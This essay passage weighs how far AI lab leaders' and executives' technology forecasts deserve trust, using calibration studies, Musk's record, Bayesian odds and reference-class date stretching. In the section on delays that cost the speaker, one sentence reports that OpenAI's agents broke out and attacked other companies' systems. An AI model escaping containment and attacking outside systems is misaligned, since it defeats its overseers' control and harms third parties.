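Executives may also underestimate how uncertain the future is. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) used quarterly surveys in which American finance chiefs predicted the stock market's return over the next year. They also gave a range that they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below and a one-in-ten chance of exceeding.

The market's return should have fallen within the finance chiefs' forecast ranges 80% of the time, but it did so only 36.3% of the time. The ranges averaged 14.5 percentage points wide and needed to be about 42.2. Finance chiefs who were too sure about the market were also too sure about their own companies' projects.

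However, the finance chiefs were not too optimistic about the market. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the survey to later years and found that the average forecast and the average return were both about 5%. The finance chiefs' ranges were too narrow, so returns fell both above and below them.

If executives were overconfident about technology in the same way, some technologies should have arrived much earlier than they forecast. The verdicts might not show this, because a forecast that comes true years early still counts as on time. But the four successes have stretch factors between 0.6 and 1, so none came very early.

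Overconfidence could still make forecasts too optimistic on average, because a project expected to take two years can finish at most two years early but can easily finish ten years late. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of finishing in its first year, 30% in its second and 20% in its third, with the other 40% spread over the following decade. An executive who honestly forecasts the second year because it is the most likely, and ignores the others, has a 60% chance of seeing the project finish late.

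### What a forecast can earn

A bold forecast can raise money, attract engineers and sell a product that does not exist yet. In *Delusions of Success*, a reply to Lovallo and Kahneman, Flyvbjerg (2003) argued that such incentives often matter more than honest optimism. His team had found that transport forecasters' errors had stayed the same size for 70 years. Because people learn from experience, he thought it unlikely that whole professions had been innocently optimistic for so long.

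Musk's forecasts for self-driving cars look similar, since he has expected success within a year or two for most of the past decade. But people can fail to learn even when they have little to gain from being wrong. Boutros and colleagues found that when the market's return landed outside a finance chief's forecast range, the next range was only about two percentage points wider on average, and by the ninth miss it was no wider.

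A comparison of railways and roads is better evidence for the effect of incentives. Railway projects typically compete with one another for government grants, so a promoter gains by exaggerating passenger numbers. Road projects usually get their money from a general budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that forecasts overestimated railway passengers by about 100% on average, while road forecasts had no such bias. In a study of 234 projects, "deliberately slanted forecasts" were a main cause of error for 25% of the railways and none of the roads. Planners also get more practice with roads, which may explain part of the difference.

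*Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) proposes that bias comes mainly from deliberate distortion in big projects that top managers care about, and mainly from honest error in small ones. A chief executive's forecast about the company's most important product would belong to the first group, so it is reasonable to suspect distortion, but that doesn't prove that any particular executive lied.

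The table can't show whether a financial stake made forecasts less accurate, because nearly everyone in it had one. Hinton had only a part-time post at Google, and his forecasts about radiologists were no more accurate than those of Khosla, who invested in medical AI.

Musk has always said he is sincere. "We say the things that we believe even when sometimes those things are delusional," he said, according to Fortune (2016). This is weak evidence, because a dishonest person could say the same. Tesla's explanation to California's regulators that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement" is more informative, because extrapolating a trend is typical of the inside view.

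### How American law treats a bad forecast

Executives can make bad forecasts at little legal risk. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 78u–5* gives public companies a "safe harbour" when investors sue them over statements about the future. It protects a company that labelled the statement as a forecast and warned of important things that could go wrong. Even without a warning, investors must prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. The law does not require anyone to update an outdated forecast.

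The protection is strong. Tesla's investors sued over its 2017 target of making 5,000 Model 3 cars a week, alleging that a factory director had told Musk there was "zero chance" of reaching it that year. In *Gregory Wochos v. Tesla, Inc* (Collins, 2021), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained that if a company has given meaningful warnings, investors cannot defeat the safe harbour merely by alleging that it knew it was unlikely to meet the target.

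Other investors sued over what Tesla and Musk said about self-driving between 2019 and 2023. A lower court dismissed the case in 2024, partly because of the safe harbour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024). The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), but did not rely on the safe harbour. It held that at least four of the eight disputed statements about timing were opinions, that the investors had not shown reason to think Musk disbelieved them, and that his financial motive was not enough to suggest fraud. The court found the investors' complaint too weak to go to trial, but did not establish that Musk was sincere.

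Companies face more legal risk when they describe what their technology can already do. *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) describes a lawsuit over General Motors' Cruise cars. The judge dismissed claims about the phrase "fully driverless" but let investors pursue claims about the more technical statement that the cars had reached Level 4. Phrases such as "we believe" helped the software company GitLab get a separate lawsuit dismissed.

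Pao and colleagues, lawyers at a firm that advises companies, expect some companies to respond by using vaguer language. That would make forecasts harder to grade, and more than a quarter of those in the table already can't be scored.

Customers can sue too. Tesla is fighting a class action in California by buyers who say it misrepresented its "self-driving" technology, according to Mealey's *Tesla Says Certified Class Did Not Prove Members Saw ‘Self-Driving’ Claim* (2026).

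### Passing a test and doing the job

The remaining explanation is that executives misjudged the work. They saw a machine succeed at a test or a demonstration and assumed it could soon do the job. But a test may not account for rare errors, the job's other tasks, or who is liable when something goes wrong.

If so, capability forecasts should do better than deployment forecasts, and displacement forecasts should do worst. The table shows that order, but the differences are tiny. Of the capability forecasts, 2 out of 10 were on time, compared with 2 out of 13 for deployment and 0 out of 3 for displacement. Driving is one reason the differences are so small. A car that can drive alone must handle rare situations, so rare errors ruined the capability forecasts as well as the deployment forecasts. All four settled capability forecasts about driving were wrong. Of the six on other subjects, two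 were on time, one was late and three were wrong.

Five of the settled forecasts did better when read narrowly than when read broadly. For example, AI soon beat radiologists at detecting single findings, but not at reading the full range of scans. Grading all five by their narrow readings would double the number of successes to eight out of 26. Some gap was inevitable because narrow claims are easier to satisfy, but its size shows how much of the apparent success depended on leaving out the harder part of the job.

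Regulation and liability explain fewer of the misses. They helped keep radiologists employed, but Tesla had no finished driverless car for regulators to block.

### Is AI the problem, or is it Musk?

Musk has made forecasts about factories, batteries and car sales as well as self-driving, so his record can show whether he is worse at forecasting AI than other things. The counts below cover the first 47 of his predictions in Hudson Labs' list, which date from February 2019 to January 2022.

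This count treats predictions that Hudson Labs labels "Autonomy / FSD" or "Robotaxi" as being about driving, and the rest as being about other subjects. It leaves out three predictions that Hudson Labs could not yet settle. A revised date for the same event counts as a new prediction.

| | Driving | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Settled predictions | 11 | 33 |
| On time | 1 (9%) | 7 (21%) |
| Missed, but came true later | 1 | 12 |
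| Missed, and has not come true | 9 | 14 |
| Delay when late | About 3.5 years | Median of 5 months, longest 23 months |

The success rates for driving and for other predictions are not clearly different. If the eight successes had fallen at random among the 44 predictions, driving would have had one or none about a third of the time. The one driving success was an easy prediction, which Musk made eight days before a limited test release. Counting Tesla's self-driving subscription and its planned $25,000 autonomous car as driving would change the scores only to 1 out of 14 for driving and 7 out of 30 for the rest.

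Musk was usually wrong about other subjects too, although Hudson Labs grades strictly. It marks his forecast that Tesla would deliver more than 500,000 cars in 2020 as a miss because the company fell 450 short.

The delays differ much more. Musk has called himself pathologically optimistic but says that he delivers in the end, according to Reuters' *Factbox-Elon Musk’s late and unfulfilled Tesla promises* (2025). That holds for his factories and new models, which typically arrived a few months late, but only one of his ten missed driving forecasts had come true by July 2026. Some of the misses outside driving were sales figures for a particular year, which could never come true late, so the real contrast is probably even greater.

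The inside view, overconfidence and incentives should affect forecasts about factories and driverless cars equally. They can explain why Musk so often missed his dates, but not why he was months late with factories and years late with driving. That difference is better explained by his misjudging the work.

Still, Musk was also very wrong about subjects other than AI. He aimed to install 1,000 solar roofs a week by the end of 2020, but by one estimate Tesla averaged only about 32 a week in its best quarter. He also expected 100 gigawatt-hours of a new type of battery cell in 2022, but production reached only a few. As with self-driving, Tesla had not made these products in large numbers before. Musk's worst forecasts may therefore have been about new technology in general, including the automation of work that needs judgment.

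### What carries over to general AI

The inside view probably affects lab leaders' forecasts of the next model's test scores less than their forecasts of AGI. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that people learn to forecast well when similar problems come up often and the results are quick and clear. Labs release models every few months and can test each one within days, but AGI will arrive only once, so nobody can practise forecasting it.

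Overconfidence should carry over fully to AGI forecasts, because it depends little on what is being forecast. It should make lab leaders too sure of their dates, though it won't necessarily make those dates too early. A lab leader who expects AGI in 2030 could therefore be surprised if it arrives in 2028, or if it still hasn't arrived by 2040.

Incentives carry over too, but they work somewhat differently. A forecast of powerful AI can attract investors, and a warning about its dangers can make a company look responsible and technically advanced. A lab can also define a milestone and then judge for itself whether it has met it, as OpenAI did with its research intern milestone. Anthropic and OpenAI were private companies when they made their 2025 forecasts, so the safe harbour did not cover them, but they also had no public shareholders who could be misled.

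Misjudging the work matters least for forecasts such as Altman's about novel insights, because a single correct proof is enough and no customer or regulator has to approve it. It matters much more for Anthropic's "powerful AI", which must work alone for days or weeks. If an AI agent has a 1% chance of making an unrecoverable error at each step, it will finish a 10-step task about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰) but a 500-step task less than 1% of the time (0.99⁵⁰⁰). An impressive short demonstration could therefore mislead a lab leader, as a smooth 15-mile ride misled car executives.

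## How much weight should a lab leader's forecast get?

Someone who ignored every lab leader would have been surprised in 2026, when AI settled famous problems in mathematics and wrote most of Anthropic's code. But believing them all would have meant expecting AI to overtake every human in 2025. Two simple calculations can help find a sensible weight between these extremes. The first shows how much a statement should change a listener's mind, and the second uses past delays to turn a predicted date into a range.

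### What a statement is worth as evidence

Suppose a listener thinks an AI milestone has a 20% chance of arriving next year, and a lab leader then announces that it will. How much the listener should learn from this depends on how likely the leader was to say it if the milestone is coming, and how likely if it is not. Bayes' rule combines these probabilities:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the statement if the event is coming ÷ chance of the statement if it is not)

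A 20% probability that the milestone is coming means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If the leader would make the statement with probability 0.9 when the milestone is coming and 0.6 when it is not, the statement multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The odds rise to 0.375, a probability of about 27% (0.375/1.375). If the second probability is 0.1 instead of 0.6, the statement multiplies the odds by 9, and the probability rises to about 69% (2.25/3.25).

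The leader is equally sure in both cases, but the cases differ in how readily the leader makes such statements when they are false. Someone who says "next year" every year is about as likely to say it when the milestone is far off as when it is near, so the ratio of those two probabilities is close to 1 and listeners learn almost nothing from the forecast.

Repeating a forecast for a fixed date adds little evidence. A leader who made the forecast in January was probably going to make it again in June, so the repeats should count only if the leader has seen new evidence in between. A listener who heard the same forecast for 2030 five times, and multiplied the odds of it coming true by 1.5 each time, would raise its probability from 20% to 65%, even if the leader had seen no new evidence.

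A habitual optimist's silence is more informative than their forecast. If a leader predicts a milestone 90% of the time when it is coming and 60% of the time when it is not, they stay silent 10% and 40% of the time, respectively. Silence should therefore lower the listener's estimate from 20% to about 6%.

The 15% success rate of executives' forecasts measures how often an event arrived on time after someone forecast it, so it can't be used for either figure. To estimate the 0.6, a grader would have to take the cases where an event was not coming and find the share in which the leader forecast it anyway. For Musk and self-driving cars, that share is close to 1. Most lab leaders have too few cases to measure, so a listener has to guess the figure and should try more than one value.

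### Stretching the date

The other calculation is a version of reference class forecasting, which predicts a project's result from the results of similar projects. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) sets out three steps: find similar past projects, work out how their results were distributed, and place the new project in that distribution. Its example is a school curriculum that Daniel Kahneman once helped a team write. The team expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. When a colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert about similar teams, the expert admitted that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish.

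The grader can multiply a technology forecast's window by the stretch factors of similar forecasts. OpenAI's goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 is a good test. The company announced it in late October 2025, so the window is 29 months.

The six settled capability forecasts about subjects other than driving are one set of similar cases. Three of the milestones have been reached, with stretch factors of 0.6 (Altman's novel insights), 0.9 (OpenAI's research intern) and 1.4 (Zuckerberg's mid-level engineer). The other three have not, and their factors are above 1.2 and above 1.5 for Musk's two dates for superhuman AI, and above 2.0 for Hinton's claim about reading scans.

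The calculation has to include the milestones that have not arrived yet, as lower bounds. The three that have arrived have an average factor of 0.97, which on its own would make the forecasters look almost perfectly punctual.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends before every patient has recovered or died. They often use the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each case only for as long as they have observed it. Two of the six milestones arrived within their windows, so four-sixths were still missing at the deadline. One of Musk's forecasts then leaves the count at 1.2 times its window, because no more time has passed. One of the remaining three milestones arrived at 1.4 times its window, which reduces the estimated share still missing to 44% (4/6 × 2/3). The estimate stops there because no later milestone in the set has arrived.

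On these figures, OpenAI has about a 33% chance of building its automated researcher by March 2028 and a 56% chance of doing so by March 2029. The full range runs from April 2027 (a factor of 0.6) to some time after August 2030 (more than 2.0). Other sets of cases give very different answers:

| Similar past cases | Stretch factors | When the automated researcher would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Two forecasts by OpenAI and its chief executive | 0.6 and 0.9 | April to December 2027 |
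| Todd's rule for AI company leaders | 1 to 3 | March 2028 to January 2033 |
| Six capability forecasts outside driving | 0.6 to more than 2.0 | April 2027 to after August 2030 |
| Musk's four capability forecasts about driving | All more than 4 | After June 2035 |

The rule in the table comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, by the writer Benjamin Todd (2026). Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and concluded that what company leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. That range overlaps with the one Greenblatt used for Amodei's coding forecast. But short forecasts tend to produce large stretch factors, so a rule based on six-month forecasts may be too pessimistic for a 29-month one.

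Flyvbjerg and colleagues write that choosing the right set of cases "involves both art and science", and here the choice moves the date by more than eight years. OpenAI's own forecasts are the closest match if the company again defines the milestone and measures the result. Forecasts about automated driving are a better match if the automated researcher must work for weeks with nobody to catch its rare mistakes. The six mixed cases are a reasonable compromise but a very small sample.

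A forecaster who dislikes the answer will be tempted to adjust it, perhaps on the grounds that AI now helps to build better AI. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) notes that the method assumes a project will do no better or worse than earlier ones. It recommends adjusting only on strong evidence, since adjustments can bring back the bias the method is meant to remove. A sharp fall in how often OpenAI's staff have to correct its agents would be strong evidence, but the company's announcement would not, because the stretched date already reflects it.

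### The argument for a discount

When Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, reviewed old forecasts about AI, it was testing a common view that repeated hype in the past makes today's projections likely to be too optimistic. Applied to lab leaders, the argument goes like this:

1. Lab leaders' dated forecasts have usually been too early.
2. Whatever made them early still affects their new forecasts.
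3. Lab leaders do not know enough that other people don't to make up for this.
4. Listeners should therefore expect things to happen later than lab leaders say, and be less sure of the date.

Lab leaders' forecasts still deserve some weight. If someone's projects always took exactly twice as long as promised, that person's forecasts would be very useful, because readers could simply double the promised time.

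The evidence that lab leaders' forecasts are usually too early is weaker than it looks. Executives as a whole were too early in 22 of 26 settled cases, but most of those cases concern cars. Lab leaders were right in two of their four settled forecasts about general AI ability. Todd also found them only slightly too optimistic, and thought superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected too little progress.

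The causes probably persist, since lab leaders still forecast from inside their own projects and still need investors. Whether they know more than outsiders is more disputed. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, argue that industry leaders are "not significantly better informed than the rest of us" and that vested interests shape what they say. Their evidence is from late 2024. Most of the industry had believed that making models bigger would keep working, until news reports revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all had trouble with their next models. Some prominent insiders then quickly began to promote a different method, giving models more computation to "think" before they answer.

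This is good evidence that the earlier confidence was too high. But a forecaster should change course after bad results, and the insiders had picked a method that worked. Narayanan and his co-authors themselves expected it could bring rapid short-term gains.

### Objections to the discount

Lab leaders see models months before the public does. This should make their forecasts of near-term capability much more reliable, because a leader who has watched a model do something is unlikely to be wrong about whether AI will soon be able to do it. Early access helps much less with a forecast for 2030, since nobody has seen the models of 2030 yet.

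A company with private knowledge can also be too cautious. In November 2025 OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. About six months later, one of its internal models disproved an Erdős conjecture. Anyone who had assumed OpenAI was too optimistic and moved its date for significant discoveries later would have been further off.

Another objection is that the record of driverless cars may be a poor guide to general AI models. A taxi company has to buy cars, map streets and get permits in each city, whereas a lab can give a new model to millions of users in a day. Narayanan has argued in reply that the outside world limits the speed of AI too. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss an agent that books travel, which has to fail in real conditions before it can learn from its failures. That takes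 time, and few customers want to risk their holidays while it learns. The objection is therefore strongest for work such as programming, where a computer can run millions of tests in private, and much weaker for medical treatment or legal advice, where mistakes hurt people.

Capability forecasts might also deserve more trust than deployment forecasts. Outside driving, two of six capability forecasts came true on time, and both deployment forecasts failed. Eight cases are too few to establish a difference, but it still makes sense to discount capability forecasts less, because labs control what they build but not what customers do with it.

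Finally, a few people dominate the sample. Leaving out Musk hardly changes the result for executives in general, since three of the other 14 forecasts came true on time, but it matters much more for lab leaders. Without him, their two settled forecasts about general ability were both right, though both came from OpenAI. Adding the programming forecasts by Amodei and Zuckerberg, which both missed their dates, brings the record to two right out of four. Musk's habits are a poor reason to discount forecasts by Amodei or Hassabis, and each leader's forecasts should be weighed mainly on that leader's own record as it grows.

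Given these objections, a lab leader's forecast of what the lab's models will do within a year deserves only a fairly small discount, but a forecast of how soon AI will do most of the work at other companies still deserves a large one.

### Warnings and delays that cost the speaker

A statement that damages the speaker's own interests is more credible, because people seldom invent such things. In January 2026 Amodei said that AI companies themselves are a serious source of risk, because they control large data centres and could influence enormous numbers of users. Axios quotes him as calling this "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to say. His statement gives regulators a reason to look harder at Anthropic, and it gave him no obvious advantage over competitors.

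Many warnings hurt a company less than they seem to. A chief executive who warns that AI agents may soon be able to take over the internet is also telling investors that the technology is very powerful. In his September essay, Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking regulation that would suit it. If warnings help a company raise money or shape the law, its leader might well issue them without good reason. The 0.1 in the earlier example then moves back towards 0.6, which makes the warning weak evidence.

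Actions that set a company back should be harder to fake than words. According to a passage StanislavKrym quoted, when Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining from November to January, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also already moved dozens of employees from building models to work such as alignment and security, and was moving more than 100 others.

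But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently did not think the essay had done the company much harm, though the rise may not mean they approved of the delay. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption, and some people may have bought shares for that reason.

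Caution can also bring benefits later. Amodei writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) only partly agrees. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it loses out in the short term, sometimes does not, and at other times acts because circumstances leave it no choice.

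How much a lab gives up to act on its forecast also matters. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the abilities of later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that Claude might go through six more generations between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of ability, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks. But Lifland calls the promise "non-negligible". In his group's model, keeping it throughout would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

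Anthropic's steps are therefore modest evidence that its leaders believe their warnings. Last summer, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. That is weaker evidence of foresight, because OpenAI acted only after its agents had broken out and attacked other companies' systems.

Spending can also reveal what a lab leader believes, though it depends on the consequences of being wrong as well. Dwarkesh Podcast's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* raised the question of whether Anthropic was buying too little computing power for a company that expected a "country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. Amodei might have privately doubted the forecast, or he might have believed it and still held back because a company that orders chips for 2027 could go bankrupt if the revenue doesn't arrive until 2029.

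### Believing a forecast and preparing for it

The same is true for anyone who has to respond to a forecast. Suppose a health service thinks there is a 10% chance that criminals will have AI able to shut down its computers by the end of 2027. Backup systems would cost $20 million and would save $400 million if the attack came. The expected saving is $40 million (0.10 × $400 million), twice their cost, so the health service should buy the backups even though it thinks the warning is 90% likely to be wrong.

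Preparing is worthwhile when the probability is higher than the cost divided by the loss it would prevent, which here is 5% (20/400). If the backups cost $60 million, the threshold would be 15%, and a 10% chance would not be enough. Waiting might also be better if engineers could install the backups in a few weeks once clearer signs appeared.

Now suppose the criminals are certain to have such AI, but its developer promises that safeguards will prevent the attack. The health service could save $20 million by relying on the promise, but it would lose $400 million if the safeguards failed. It should therefore skip the backups only if it is more than 95% sure that the safeguards will work. With the same costs, it should act on a warning if it is more than 5% sure that the warning is right.

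No lab leader has a record that could justify 95% confidence in a date for solving alignment, because none of the promised dates has arrived yet. Governments and companies should therefore plan for the possibility that such promises fail, even when they think the leaders are sincere.

Caution is not always the less harmful choice. Hinton's forecast could have justified teaching radiologists to use AI, which would have been cheap and useful even if he was wrong, but not closing training programmes, because hospitals could not have replaced the lost radiologists quickly. Slowing AI down can also do harm. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that medicine learned to cure a few years later, and delaying useful research could cause similar losses for many other families. A 10% risk may be enough to justify paying for backups but far too small to justify stopping all research, unless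 the possible harm is far greater.

### Making forecasts easier to weigh

Lab leaders could remove much of this guesswork by making short-term forecasts. In Epoch AI's survey about 2025, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. The scores at the end of the year were therefore partial evidence about which group understood AI better. They were only partial evidence because someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think that human-level AI is far away.

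OpenAI could do something similar for its automated researcher. It could forecast what share of its agents' successful tasks will still need human intervention in June 2027, and state in advance how it will choose the tasks and what counts as an intervention. If the forecast missed by a lot, outsiders would learn that the March 2028 date was in doubt while they still had time to change their plans.

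Leaders should also replace words such as "could" with probabilities, preferably for several dates. If Amodei had given his warning about a takeover of the internet a 15% chance by September 2027 and 40% by September 2029, listeners could have weighed those figures against their own costs. They could also learn a good deal about his calibration from 30 such forecasts, though little from one.

Someone then has to grade the forecasts in public. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known forecasts about AI and links each verdict to dated evidence. By September it had settled five and counted one as a success, the forecast that AI would achieve a gold-medal result at the mathematics olympiad. It marks Altman's forecast about agents joining the workforce as a miss, although he said only that they "may" do so. He and the graders could have avoided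 the argument over that verdict by agreeing on how to judge the forecast when he made it.

Public evidence is not enough to judge forecasts about models a lab has not released. Amodei wants companies to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, as some banks do with supervisors. In October Anthropic gave such access to six METR staff and agreed not to veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Their main task is to check safety practices, but they could also judge whether Anthropic has built "powerful AI" by early 2027, or whether an automated researcher works without correction.

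Some decisions can depend on observed capabilities instead of dates. OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August because of early signs of dangerous hacking ability, so it did not need to have predicted the month. A commitment to act on such signs takes effect whenever the capability arrives, and does little harm if that is later than expected.

Commitments based on capability need good tests, though, and Lifland thinks disputes over which models are too dangerous are unavoidable while the science of measuring risk is so immature. He would rather limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research. Such a limit is easier to define, but it also restricts harmless experiments. A company that relies on capability tests should set its threshold well below the level at which serious harm becomes possible, because tests can miss abilities, and improving security can take months.
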